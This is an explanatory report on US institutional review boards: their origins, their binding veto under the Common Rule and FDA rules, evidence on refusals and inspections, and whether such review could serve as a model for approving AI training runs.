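# Institutional Review Boards as Binding Vetoes and as a Model for Reviewing AI Training Runs

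## What institutional review boards are and how they came about

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it begins. It can approve a study, require changes, reject it, or stop it later. Most committees in a university or a company only advise the person who decides, but in the United States, where federal rules apply, no dean, hospital director or university president can approve a study that the IRB has not approved. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics statements, impact assessments and codes of conduct for artificial intelligence (AI) produce plenty of knowledge about risk but give no one the authority to act on it. They point to IRBs as a precedent for reviewers with the power to refuse.

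About 1,800 organisations in the United States run about 2,300 boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Most boards are in universities. Others are independent IRBs, which belong to no hospital or university and review studies for a fee. Independent boards reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021.

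### From scandal to regulation

Prior review of research began before the scandals usually cited as the reason for it. In 1953 the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's research hospital, adopted a policy under which people with no stake in a study reviewed it before it began. A timeline from Missouri Western State University treats that policy as the precedent for the IRB. Elsewhere, researchers mostly relied on their own judgement. In 1962 a Boston University institute wrote to 86 departments of medicine to ask about their practices. Of the 52 that replied, only nine had a written procedure for clinical research.

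The case that alarmed officials came a year later, at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, worked with Emanuel Mandel, the hospital's director of medicine, to inject patients with live cancer cells and learn how the body rejects foreign tissue. Southam later admitted to injecting 22 people, Gizmodo reports. The doctors told the patients to expect something experimental but did not mention cancer cells. The US Public Health Service had paid for part of the work, according to ACHRE, a presidential committee that traced this history in the 1990s. By 1965 a government lawyer was writing to the Surgeon General about the Service's possible responsibility. New York's Board of Regents censured both doctors and put them on probation. Southam's fellow cancer researchers nonetheless elected him vice president of their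 national association in 1967 and president the year after.

At Willowbrook State School, an institution for mentally disabled children on Staten Island, a research team led by Saul Krugman studied hepatitis from the 1950s into the 1970s. More than 700 children took part, and the researchers fed almost 100 of them a preparation of the virus made from other children's stool, according to *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in pandemics. The parents had signed consent forms, but later investigations suggested that the school had made enrolment in the study a condition of admission. Krugman defended the work for the rest of his life. According to ACHRE, the editors of *The Lancet* sided with a critic who called it unjustifiable, while the editors of two leading American medical journals sided with Krugman.

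James Shannon, then director of NIH, concluded from the Brooklyn case and others that a doctor running an experiment may not be the right person to judge alone whether it is acceptable, because that doctor is after knowledge as well as the patient's good. Shannon's advisers chose committee review over a national code because they thought that any code covering all of medicine would be either too vague to guide anyone or too specific to fit. On 8 February 1966 the Surgeon General announced that the Public Health Service would fund research on people only if a committee of the researcher's colleagues reviewed it first. The committee had to look at the rights and welfare of the subjects, how the researcher would obtain consent, and the risks and possible medical benefits. That July the Service began to accept one standing promise from each institution in place of a promise with every grant application.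 The arrangement survives in the Federalwide Assurance. Before an institution can receive funds for research on people, it must give the health department this written promise to follow the federal rules.

Pressure from inside the profession grew the same year. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* recounts that Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an article describing ethical faults in 22 studies by respected investigators.

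Throughout this period, the Public Health Service was running the Tuskegee study. Beginning in 1932, it followed 400 African American men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, and a comparison group without it, to see what the disease does when untreated. The men were poor sharecroppers. The researchers did not tell the men with syphilis that they had it, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The study ended only after the journalist Jean Heller exposed it in July 1972. By then the Service had required prior review of its grantees' research for six years and of its own in-house research for nearly five. Tuskegee is now the standard argument for IRBs, but it also shows that an abusive study can continue even when review is required.

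Congress considered several remedies. A bill from Senator Hubert Humphrey would have created a national board with authority over experiments on people, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's authority over the stock market. Congress instead kept the local committees and put them into law. The National Research Act of July 1974 required any organisation that applied for health department funding for biomedical or behavioural research on people to have an IRB. It also created a commission to work out the principles that such research should follow.

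The commission met for nearly four years, including four days in February 1976 at the Belmont conference centre, which gave its report a name. *The Belmont Report*, dated 18 April 1979, rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to, which leads to informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms, which leads to an assessment of risks and benefits. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it governs the choice of subjects. The report cites Tuskegee under justice because the researchers used disadvantaged rural Black men to study a disease that was not confined to them.

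The Belmont Report acknowledges that its principles can conflict. For example, respect for prisoners' choices suggests that they should be free to volunteer for experiments, but the pressures of prison life suggest that their choice may not be free. The principles don't settle such cases, so a board has to decide, and two careful boards could reach different decisions.

The IRB system reached its present scope in two further steps. In 1981 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to require IRB review and informed consent for clinical studies of the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to reform IRBs, points out that this brought in privately funded trials. In 1991 the health department and other federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared policy on research with human subjects, which they revised in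 2017. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) enforces the rule for research that the department conducts or supports.

### One study, from protocol to yearly review

Suppose a doctor at a university hospital wants to test a new drug for chronic insomnia. The doctor first writes a protocol, a study plan that covers who may take part, what will happen to them, what could go wrong, and how the team will look after the data. The doctor then sends the protocol and a draft consent form to the IRB.

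The next step is to decide how full a review the study needs, which depends mostly on whether it poses more than minimal risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), which contains the Common Rule, treats a study's risk as minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

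If the doctor only wanted to send out an anonymous questionnaire about sleep, the study would be exempt. Someone at the institution, other than the researcher as OHRP's guidance recommends, would check that it fits a category on the federal list, and the board would not need to discuss it. If the doctor wanted to interview people and collect saliva samples, the study could probably get expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member reads the protocol without calling a meeting. That reviewer can approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can refuse it.

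A trial of a new drug goes to the full board from the start. The board must have at least five members, including at least one mainly concerned with science, at least one mainly concerned with something else, and at least one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in the study may answer questions but takes no part in the review. More than half the members, including a non-scientist, must attend, and more than half of those present must vote for the study. A five-member board can therefore meet with three members present and approve a trial with two votes.

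Before approving a study, the board's members must find that its design avoids unnecessary risk, for instance by using blood that patients would give for their treatment anyway. The remaining risks must be reasonable given what the patients may gain and what researchers may learn. The members also check that the choice of subjects is fair, that the plan protects privacy, and that someone will monitor the incoming data for signs of harm where the study calls for it.

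Much of the work concerns informed consent, which is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning, in language they can understand, what it involves. The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Brooklyn patients lacked information, and the Willowbrook parents may not have agreed voluntarily. For the insomnia trial, the consent form must open with the key facts that would help someone decide whether to join. It must state the study's purpose and length, the procedures, the foreseeable risks, any other treatments worth considering, and what happens if the drug injures someone. It must also say that patients can leave at any time without penalty, and it cannot ask them to sign away their legal rights.

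The board can now approve the trial, refuse it, or require changes first. It might require the form to warn about drowsiness while driving the next morning, or the doctor to exclude patients who take certain other medicines. The board sends its decision to the doctor and the institution in writing. If it refuses the trial, it must give its reasons and let the doctor respond.

Once the board approves the trial, the doctor can start enrolling patients. The board then reviews the trial again at least once a year, which the rules call continuing review. The doctor needs approval for any change to the protocol, unless the change removes an immediate danger to a patient, and must promptly report unexpected problems that put people at risk. The board can suspend or end its approval if patients come to unexpected serious harm or the doctor departs from what the board required. If the trial expands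 to other hospitals with federal support, one board, called the single IRB, will normally review it for all the American sites.

### Training runs, frontier models and deployment

Anyone who wants to review AI in this way has to decide which step the reviewers should approve. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Computers process large amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the model's output. For the largest models this takes weeks or months. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time; Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* uses the word simply for the most advanced models. Lawmakers tend to want a measurable criterion, so a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.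 The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Deployment means putting the trained model to use, whether inside the company that made it or with the public.

An IRB decides before the first volunteer enrols, so the closest match in AI would be approval before a training run starts. Sahoo and colleagues propose a narrower veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research. It would be aimed mainly at military and surveillance uses and would not cover inquiry or publication. ARI's blueprint would let the government go to court to block development, internal deployment or outside use if the blueprint's other safeguards fail.

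### What could show whether the veto works

Sahoo and colleagues say that binding vetoes, including IRBs, have successfully constrained dangerous technologies, but this is hard to establish for IRBs. GAO found that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because there is no validated measure of protection and partly because boards are only one of several safeguards. A trial may go well because of the board's review or because the researcher planned it carefully from the start.

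Official records of refusals, required changes and inspection findings can show how often boards use their power, but a low number of refusals could mean either that a board is timid or that researchers drop their worst ideas before submitting them. Test submissions avoid part of this problem. The tester sends the same made-up protocol to one or more boards, knowing in advance what a careful reader should notice. Observers who sit in on meetings learn what members spend their time on, but only at boards that let them in.

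Case histories of deaths and halted research give the most detail about how a review failed or what was lost in a shutdown. They are also the least typical evidence, because nobody investigates a trial in which nothing went wrong. Delay is easier to measure, since boards and researchers record dates, but estimating how many lives were lost to it requires assumptions about how well the treatment works and how quickly doctors would have adopted it. Researchers' own testimony helps identify rules that seem pointless to the people who must follow them, but researchers have an interest in lighter review. All of this evidence concerns research on people. The case for giving reviewers of AI training runs the same veto power rests on an analogy with that research, and on a much smaller body of evidence about the review boards that AI organisations have set up for themselves.

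## What the federal rule says and how far the veto reaches

Suppose the board refuses the insomnia trial and the hospital's director thinks the refusal is a mistake. The director can argue with the members or ask the doctor to change the protocol, but cannot let the trial go ahead. Section 46.112 of the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, as of 4 June 2026) allows an institution's officials to review research that an IRB has approved and to approve or disapprove it themselves. But they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB".

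The director can stop a trial that the board has approved, perhaps because the hospital is short of nurses, but cannot allow one that the board has refused. This protects patients from studies that should not happen. However, if the board wrongly refuses a good study, nobody else at the hospital can overrule it.

The FDA has a similar rule for the trials it regulates, 21 CFR 56.112. Its text, in eCFR's *Review by institution*, differs from section 46.112 only in having "these regulations" where the Common Rule has "this policy". According to the preamble to FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Standards for Institutional Review Boards for Clinical Investigations* (1981), the agency worked with the health department on a joint task force to match the two rules, so that a board reviewing both kinds of research could follow one standard. Other agencies that adopted the Common Rule repeat the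 veto in their own regulations. For example, the Agency for International Development's rule, in eCFR's *Review by Institution*, has the same sentence.

### The powers behind the veto

Under section 46.109, a board can require changes to a study. This power works as a conditional veto, since the study can't start until the researcher makes the changes. The section requires written reasons only for a refusal, so a board doesn't have to explain an approval.

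The board doesn't have to tell any federal office about a refusal, which makes refusals hard to count nationally. The board's minutes must record the votes for and against, the abstentions, and the reasons for any refusal or required change. The institution has to keep the minutes for at least three years and show them to federal inspectors who ask.

Section 46.113 extends the veto to studies already running. The board could suspend the insomnia trial if the doctor enrolled patients the board had told the doctor to exclude, or perhaps if a patient had an unexpected seizure. The board must report a suspension promptly to the researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the federal agency concerned. It can also send someone to watch the doctor obtain consent or carry out the research, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to report a problem.

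How much this protects anyone depends on who sits on the board. Section 46.107 lets one member count as both the required non-scientist and the required outsider. Under section 46.108, the board cannot approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist attends, but no outsider has to be present. Approval takes a majority of the members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and a tie leaves the study unapproved. The board can invite experts when its members lack the knowledge to judge a study, but the experts cannot vote.

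The Common Rule bars members with a "conflicting interest" from reviewing a study but doesn't define the term. It can't cover every employee of the institution receiving the grant, since only one member has to come from outside. A board made up mostly of a university's own staff can therefore rule on a study that would bring the university millions of dollars. The Common Rule also doesn't settle who appoints the members, how long they serve, or whether the institution can remove them. The FDA's IRB regulations define an IRB as a group that an institution has formally designated, so the director who cannot overrule the board may well have helped to choose it.

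### What a board may weigh

To approve a study, the board must find that it meets every requirement in section 46.111. At least on paper, the researchers therefore have to show that the insomnia trial meets them all, and the board can refuse it without proving that it is dangerous.

The hardest requirement to apply is that the risks to subjects must be "reasonable" in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. The rule contains no formula for this and no maximum risk, but the board should count only the risks and benefits that come from the research itself. If the patients in the insomnia trial would take a standard sleeping pill anyway, the side effects of that pill don't count against the trial.

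Section 46.111(a)(2) narrows the comparison further. When the board adds up a study's risks, it "should not consider possible long-range effects" of putting the findings to use. The rule's only example is the effect of research on public policy, so this limit seems meant to stop a board from blocking a study because its members fear what others will do with the findings.

Suppose researchers study whether people on unemployment benefits look harder for work when the payments shrink. Some board members may worry that legislators will use the results to cut benefits for everyone. They should leave that worry out of the decision, but they can still ask whether the study would cost its participants money, or whether a leak of the interview notes could get someone into trouble. The sentence also doesn't exclude harms just because they are slow to appear. If the insomnia drug might damage patients'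 livers ten years later, the board should weigh that as a risk of taking the drug.

A board therefore counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but doesn't count harm from later uses of that knowledge against it. The risk requirement also covers only "subjects" and leaves out bystanders, even though researchers must report unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk once a study is running. Both limits matter for AI, where most of the feared harm would fall on people who took no part in the research. However, the rule says only that a board "should not" consider long-range effects, which is softer than the "shall" that the rest of the section uses for required findings.

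### Money and data as enforcement

Federal funding gives the veto much of its force. Besides the written promise in its Federalwide Assurance, an institution must certify to the agency paying for the research that an IRB has approved each non-exempt study. The study cannot start until the agency receives the certification, and section 46.122 bars spending federal funds on research that doesn't meet the rule's requirements.

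An institution that breaks its promise can lose more than one grant. If an agency head finds that it has materially failed to comply, the agency can suspend or end support for any project. The agency can also hold the failure against the institution, or the researcher who led the work, when they next apply. It can even consider failures to protect research subjects in studies that no federal rule covered. The agency can also limit how long an assurance lasts or attach conditions to it. Because one assurance covers many studies, a restriction can affect laboratories uninvolved in the original problem. These penalties give a university president a strong reason to make researchers obey the board, even when the president thinks it is wrong.

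Several commenters on the FDA's draft rules asked it to require assurances too. The agency declined, explaining in 1981 that the paperwork would burden institutions and the government more than the benefits justified. It estimated that some 2,000 boards had reviewed studies meant for FDA approval, and that about 500 of them had already given the health department a general assurance. It would rely on education and inspections for the rest.

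The FDA also has power over the companies that pay for trials, because they need its permission to sell their products. Under section 56.103 of the FDA's IRB regulations, a trial that must be submitted to the agency in advance cannot begin without an IRB's approval. The FDA may also disregard data from a trial that no IRB reviewed, which could waste years of spending. The company may still have to submit the results, so it can't use the missing review as an excuse to withhold unfavorable ones.

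### Research that no board has to approve

The veto doesn't reach all research on people, because it depends heavily on funding and product approval. The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. In 2014, Facebook drew criticism for covertly altering thousands of users' newsfeeds to see how posts affected their moods, according to Swissinfo. Neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules require a company to get IRB approval for such a test if it pays for the test itself and isn't testing a product that the FDA regulates. State law may add requirements, and an institution can choose to review more than it has to.

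The government has considered closing this gap. Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research?* described a proposal to cover every study at an institution that receives government funding, even if a drug company paid for the study. The current Common Rule has no such provision. The 1991 text of the Code of Federal Regulations also required an institution's assurance to state the principles it would follow in all its research on people, whether or not federal rules applied, but the current rule has dropped that requirement.

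Some federally funded work falls outside the rule because of the rule's definitions. A "human subject" is a living person whom the researcher deals with directly or whose identifiable private information or tissue the researcher uses. The definition of "research" excludes journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigations and authorised national security operations. No board has to approve a study of hospital records if the hospital has removed names and other identifiers and the researcher cannot readily tell whose records they are. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes the worry that AI and other new tools make it easier to identify the people in such records. Federal agencies are supposed to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years.

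Exempt research does involve human subjects but falls into one of eight categories. These include studies of ordinary teaching methods, taste tests of wholesome food, and government studies of public benefit programmes. Another category covers brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand, such as asking them to solve puzzles under noisy conditions. If the researcher plans to mislead them, they must agree to that beforehand too. Some exemptions still require a limited review, in which an IRB checks the privacy safeguards or consent arrangements and can refuse the study.

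HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the department is considering a revision of the Common Rule that would widen exemptions for certain low-risk research and make review of trivial protocol changes more flexible. HHS had not published the proposed text as of 20 September 2026, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan.

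### Ways round a refusal

Nobody inside the institution can overrule the board, but the government can waive the requirement for its approval. Unless another law forbids it, the head of a federal agency can waive some or all of the Common Rule for a particular study or a whole class of studies. The procedures used instead must be consistent with the principles of the Belmont Report, and the agency must normally publish an advance notice that justifies the waiver. The 1991 text required a published notice, but it did not require a justification or consistency with the Belmont Report. The FDA can waive any of its own IRB requirements, including the review itself, if the company or researcher behind a study applies.

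The FDA's rules also let a doctor give an experimental drug without the board's prior review when the patient's life is in danger, no acceptable standard treatment exists, and there is no time to ask the board. The doctor must report the emergency use to the board within five working days, and the board must review any later use of the drug at that institution.

Section 46.207 lets the health secretary fund a study on pregnant women, fetuses or newborns that a board doesn't believe meets the special rules for these groups. The board must first find that the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting their health or welfare. The secretary must then consult a panel of experts and hold a public meeting.

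A researcher whose study is refused can revise the protocol and resubmit it, and the Common Rule sets no limit on resubmissions. The rule also doesn't forbid taking the study to a different board. Section 46.112 requires the approval of "an IRB", so on the wording alone, a second board's approval would be enough. In practice the institution would have to document that it relies on the second board, and it could decline to do so. If every board refuses, the rule provides no appeal to OHRP or anyone else.

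The choice of board matters even more when a study has many sites. If each hospital uses its own board, a refusal stops the study only at that hospital, but where the Common Rule's single-IRB requirement applies, one refusal stops it at every American site. The funding agency either names the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes, so the applicants may have some say in who reviews them. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a law firm's summary of a federal plan to speed up clinical trials, lists a possible FDA rule that would also require a single IRB for multi-site studies.

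### Zurich's advisory committee

An ethics committee without a veto can look much like an IRB until researchers disagree with it. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025 to test whether AI could change people's minds about contentious topics. They ran it on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it.

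The researchers' AI accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In some of them the software posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The people it argued with had not agreed to be in an experiment.

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences saw the plan in April 2024, about seven months before the experiment began. The researchers presented it as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarisation, and Swissinfo reports that it was the only one to use AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's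 rules, a university spokesperson, Rita Ziegler, later told Retraction Watch. The researchers then ran the experiment without users' consent and, as Horizons reports, in violation of Reddit's guidelines.

Ziegler said that the committee's recommendations have no legal force and that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out the project. Ho (2025), reporting for the *Washington Post*, got the same answer from the university. Yet Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university was standing by its "approval" of the study. If the committee could only recommend, its approval was at most a favourable opinion, not the permission that an American study under the Common Rule needs before it can start.

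After the experiment ended, the university gave the principal investigator a warning and Reddit prepared formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Neither measure could give the forum's users the choice they should have had beforehand.

Under the Common Rule, the study would probably have needed a board's approval. It would not have qualified for the exemption for brief, harmless experiments, because the users had not agreed in advance. A board could have waived consent only if it found that the risk was minimal, that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and that the waiver would not harm users' rights and welfare. The board could also have made the Zurich committee's third recommendation, that researchers follow the forum's rules, a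 condition of approval.

A lenient board might still have approved the experiment. Boards judge minimal risk against the risks of daily life, and people who argue with strangers online already encounter many made-up life stories.

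## What official records show about refusals, changes and inspections

American boards rarely refuse a study outright and far more often ask for changes. In the available counts, most of them decades old, boards formally refused fewer than one proposal in a hundred.

The most detailed figures on changes come from *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998), a survey for NIH covering 491 boards that together handled about 105,000 new studies in a year. Of the 632 researchers who replied, 43 percent had changed their protocol because of issues the board raised. The share was 49 percent when the full board reviewed the study and 24 percent when the study had expedited review. However, only about half of the researchers sampled replied, and NIH never funded the completion of the volume containing the questionnaires, according to the National Academies'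 *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*.

Counts of refusals are older still. The table combines figures that Bell and colleagues and the National Academies took from earlier studies.

| Proposals | Outcomes short of refusal | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 at 61 institutions, 1974–75 | Changes or requests for information in 50 to 55% | About 20 |
| 133 a year at the average board, from a 1982 survey of chairs | 52 sent back, 2 withdrawn | 1 |
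| 168 new protocols at one teaching hospital, published 1984 | 64% approved with comments, 8% deferred | 0 |
| 181 political science protocols, published 1987 | 22 cleared after changes | 0 |

Formal refusals understate how often a board's objections end a study. The teaching hospital's board refused no protocols, but it deferred 13. Researchers revised nine of these and got approval, and dropped the other four. In the 1982 survey, researchers withdrew two proposals for every one rejected. If every dropped or withdrawn proposal counts as a refusal, the refusal rate rises to a little over 2 percent in both cases.

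### Why so few refusals?

A low refusal rate could mean that boards are timid, that researchers hold back their worst ideas, or that boards fix weak studies instead of refusing them. Official records provide some evidence about these explanations.

Boards may once have approved many projects with little scrutiny. In a 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards, 34 percent had never changed or rejected a project. By the 1990s, the concern was that boards reviewed studies too quickly. Bell and colleagues found that the busiest tenth of boards spent about three minutes of meeting time on each new study that went to the full board, compared with 21 minutes at the least busy tenth. But most of the work happens before the meeting. Members and staff at the busiest boards spent about seven hours in total on each new study.

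Seventy-three percent of the boards approved no more than a quarter of protocols exactly as submitted, so these boards were not simply approving everything. Yet more than half of the researchers reported no changes, perhaps because many did not count a clarification or a reworded sentence as a change.

Among researchers who had changed something at the board's request, 78 percent had changed the consent form, 11 percent the recruitment of subjects and 6 percent the scientific design. A new consent form can matter a great deal if the old one left out a serious risk, but only 11 percent of chairs said that forms often understated or omitted risks, while 60 percent said that forms were often too technical or unclear. In the 1974–75 study, the forms were on average no more readable or complete after the boards had changed them.

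Asked about the review's overall effect, 39 percent of researchers said it had strengthened the protection of their subjects, 60 percent said it had made no difference and 1 percent said it had weakened it. Researchers may not be the best judges of this, but outside readers also found faults in studies that had passed review. ACHRE's reviewers read 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded in the early 1990s. According to the National Academies, they gave 14 percent of the protocols one of the two worst scores for ethical concerns, and all of those studies carried more than minimal risk. Two-thirds of the sample involved radiation, so it may not represent research in general.

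A required change may also have nothing to do with protecting subjects. RAND's *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics*, a survey of boards before the 2019 rule change, found that many institutions use IRB review as a convenient checkpoint for other kinds of review.

Deterrence is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody records the studies that researchers decided not to submit. The only evidence is opinion. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 64 percent of researchers said that the steps researchers take to win approval do a lot to protect subjects, and 58 percent said the same of the board's own actions. If the researchers are right, much of a board's effect comes before it sees the protocol. The prospect of review could also discourage good studies.

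A third of board chairs knew of at least one researcher in the past year who had started a study without approval. Thirty-seven percent said their board had suspended or ended at least one approved study that year. Of that 37 percent, 48 percent cited a researcher's failure to get approval to continue as a reason, and 19 percent cited harm to a subject.

The figures show that review boards have done more than rubber-stamp proposals, at least since the 1970s. They best fit the view that boards mainly repair proposals, although much of the repair was to wording. They don't show how large the deterrent effect is.

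### A record of refused studies

Simon Whitney, a physician who has written critically about IRBs, says there is no national database of refused studies. Without one, it is hard to tell how many refusals prevented harm and how many blocked useful research.

Such a record would have to start with the protocol as the researcher first submitted it, its level of risk and the kind of board that reviewed it. It would need the board's vote, its reasons and every change it demanded. It would also have to cover what happened to the study afterwards, including any resubmission to the same board or another. To judge whether boards refuse the right studies, experts would have to assess a sample of refused and approved protocols without knowing the decisions.

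Boards already record much of the relevant information in their minutes. But when organisations register their boards with the health department, they give only an approximate number of protocols reviewed, and even that number is unreliable. GAO found 96 organisations, with 301 boards in all, that had each entered the same count for every board they ran. One organisation had entered the combined total for its eight boards under each of them. OHRP told GAO that it does not verify the numbers, although both it and the FDA use them to choose which boards to inspect.

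### How often inspectors visit

OHRP officials told GAO that they aim for three or four routine inspections a year. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the office completed 29 routine inspections and 59 in response to allegations, while overseeing boards at more than 1,600 organisations. It completed one routine inspection in 2018, one in 2019, and none in 2020 or 2021. It had about 21 staff, three or four of whom worked on compliance.

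The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year over the same period, enough to reach roughly 13 percent of the organisations it oversees each year. Its inspections are much lighter than OHRP's. An FDA inspector reads up to three protocols and up to a year of the board's minutes, while OHRP sends eight to ten people, who go through 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet once or twice.

This probably explains part of the gap between the two agencies' findings. OHRP concluded that the board had broken the rules in 52 percent of its routine inspections, while the FDA found problems serious enough for official action in only 4 percent of its inspections. The two figures also measure different things, since OHRP's covers any violation by the board and the FDA's leaves out the less serious ones.

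Regulators rarely penalized boards. In those 12 years, the FDA restricted the work of eight boards, for example by barring them from approving new studies, and OHRP restricted none.

Federal officials had been much more aggressive around 2000. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000), OHRP's predecessor, OPRR, visited ten institutions between June 1998 and March 2000 and examined documents from more than 140 others. OPRR made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research. In one case, people who had declined to join a study complained because researchers kept contacting them. The board had never reviewed the study's recruitment procedures, which included a document on how to persuade reluctant people to enrol.

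*Common compliance problems*, a trade-press article, counts 1,120 citations that federal officials issued between October 1998 and June 2002. Of the 155 institutions it covers, only 13 received none. The 155 were not typical, because OPRR mostly investigated where someone had complained, but officials who looked hard seem to have usually found something.

In its letters to boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The health secretary's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP (2023), notes that FDA inspectors are unlikely to fault a board for misjudging the balance of risks and benefits. A board could therefore approve a dangerous trial and still pass inspection if its minutes and written procedures were in order.

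### Independent boards and their owners

Independent IRBs make up 2 percent of American boards but reviewed nearly half of the research on investigational drugs in 2021. GAO found that two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the independent boards' share. That works out to around 44 percent of all research on investigational drugs. Both companies grew by merging with and buying other boards, and both had private-equity owners when GAO reported. The 2021 figures may be a little high because the pandemic had shut down much university and hospital research, but the independent boards' share had already reached 41 percent in 2020.

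Several things drove this growth. Drug companies paid for more trials and wanted quick reviews. Federal agencies encouraged, and in some cases required, studies with many sites to use a single IRB, and independent boards had the staff to do that work. OHRP also made clear that a hospital using an outside board would not be liable for that board's violations.

An independent board earns its fees from the people whose studies it judges, and they can take their business elsewhere if it refuses too many. Three of the experts GAO interviewed thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client. The company that runs a board may also sell advice on designing trials, and its investors may own stakes in the firms that sponsor trials.

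University boards also have a conflict of interest, because their institutions are partly funded by research grants. Federal rules don't require either kind of board to manage the financial interests of its parent organisation, though many do so voluntarily. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample barred people who worked on the company's business operations from serving on the board.

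Board members don't always obey the ban on reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which 25 percent of those with a conflict had voted on the related protocol.

It is hard to tell whether independent boards do worse work, and none of the evidence here compares what happened to the patients. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 7 percent of its inspections of independent boards, against 4 percent overall. In 2009, GAO tested three independent boards by sending them a made-up study, and one approved it. But one expert told GAO that boards with private-equity backing had well-trained staff and plenty of resources. OHRP could have added useful evidence, but it thought its authority over independent boards was unclear until 2018. It completed its first routine inspection of one in 2022 and found violations.

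In a review finished in May 2024, the FDA found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had picked for inspection, according to GAO's follow-up. It now intends to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what the agency says it can manage, though it carried out 336 in fiscal year 1999.

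### Attempts to measure protection

Inspections show whether boards follow the rules, but as of 2023 neither agency had tried to find out whether following them makes anyone safer. The health department's inspector general had recommended work on performance measures as early as 1998. During the last revision of the Common Rule, officials considered a central database of medical problems that occur during studies, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that figures from such different studies would be comparable.

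GAO cites a systematic review by Abbott and Grady (2011) of 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies documented inefficiency and inconsistent decisions, but none evaluated how effective the boards were.

The burdens of review are better studied than its benefits, partly because they are easier to count. A researcher can add up the hours and weeks that review takes, but a harm that a board prevented leaves no record. The University of Pennsylvania, which hosts a consortium on research ethics oversight, gives the same explanation. The shortage of evidence for benefits is therefore only weak evidence that review has none.

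After GAO's report, OHRP asked its advisory committee, SACHRP, what makes a board effective and how to measure that. In October 2023, SACHRP replied that it thought scandals like those that led to IRBs had become less common, but it could not say how much the boards had contributed. Researchers are also better trained now, and medicine is more open. The committee wrote that the effect of review is difficult to separate from other influences without a randomised trial or something like it.

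The committee then considered alternatives. Officials could count the members who have passed an examination, but a trained member may still be overworked. They could require accreditation, which only a small share of boards have, but the cost might force smaller boards to close. They could survey research participants, though few of them know what an IRB is. The committee also suggested judging whether a board's decisions are reasonable enough that even a critic could see the board's point of view. Reasonableness is the closest of these measures to a board's purpose, but the committee admitted that it would be very hard to measure consistently.

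Any measure could also distort the boards' work, a danger the committee compared to schools teaching to the test. If officials rewarded boards for a high refusal rate, for example, boards could improve their scores by refusing good studies.

For the short term, SACHRP recommended more money for inspections, training and peer review, while acknowledging that existing standards are only proxies for effectiveness. It also recommended grants to study how to measure effectiveness properly. OHRP and the FDA held a public meeting on four possible approaches in October 2024, but the health department adopted no new measure. GAO still closed its recommendation as implemented, because it had asked the agencies to consult people and they had done so.

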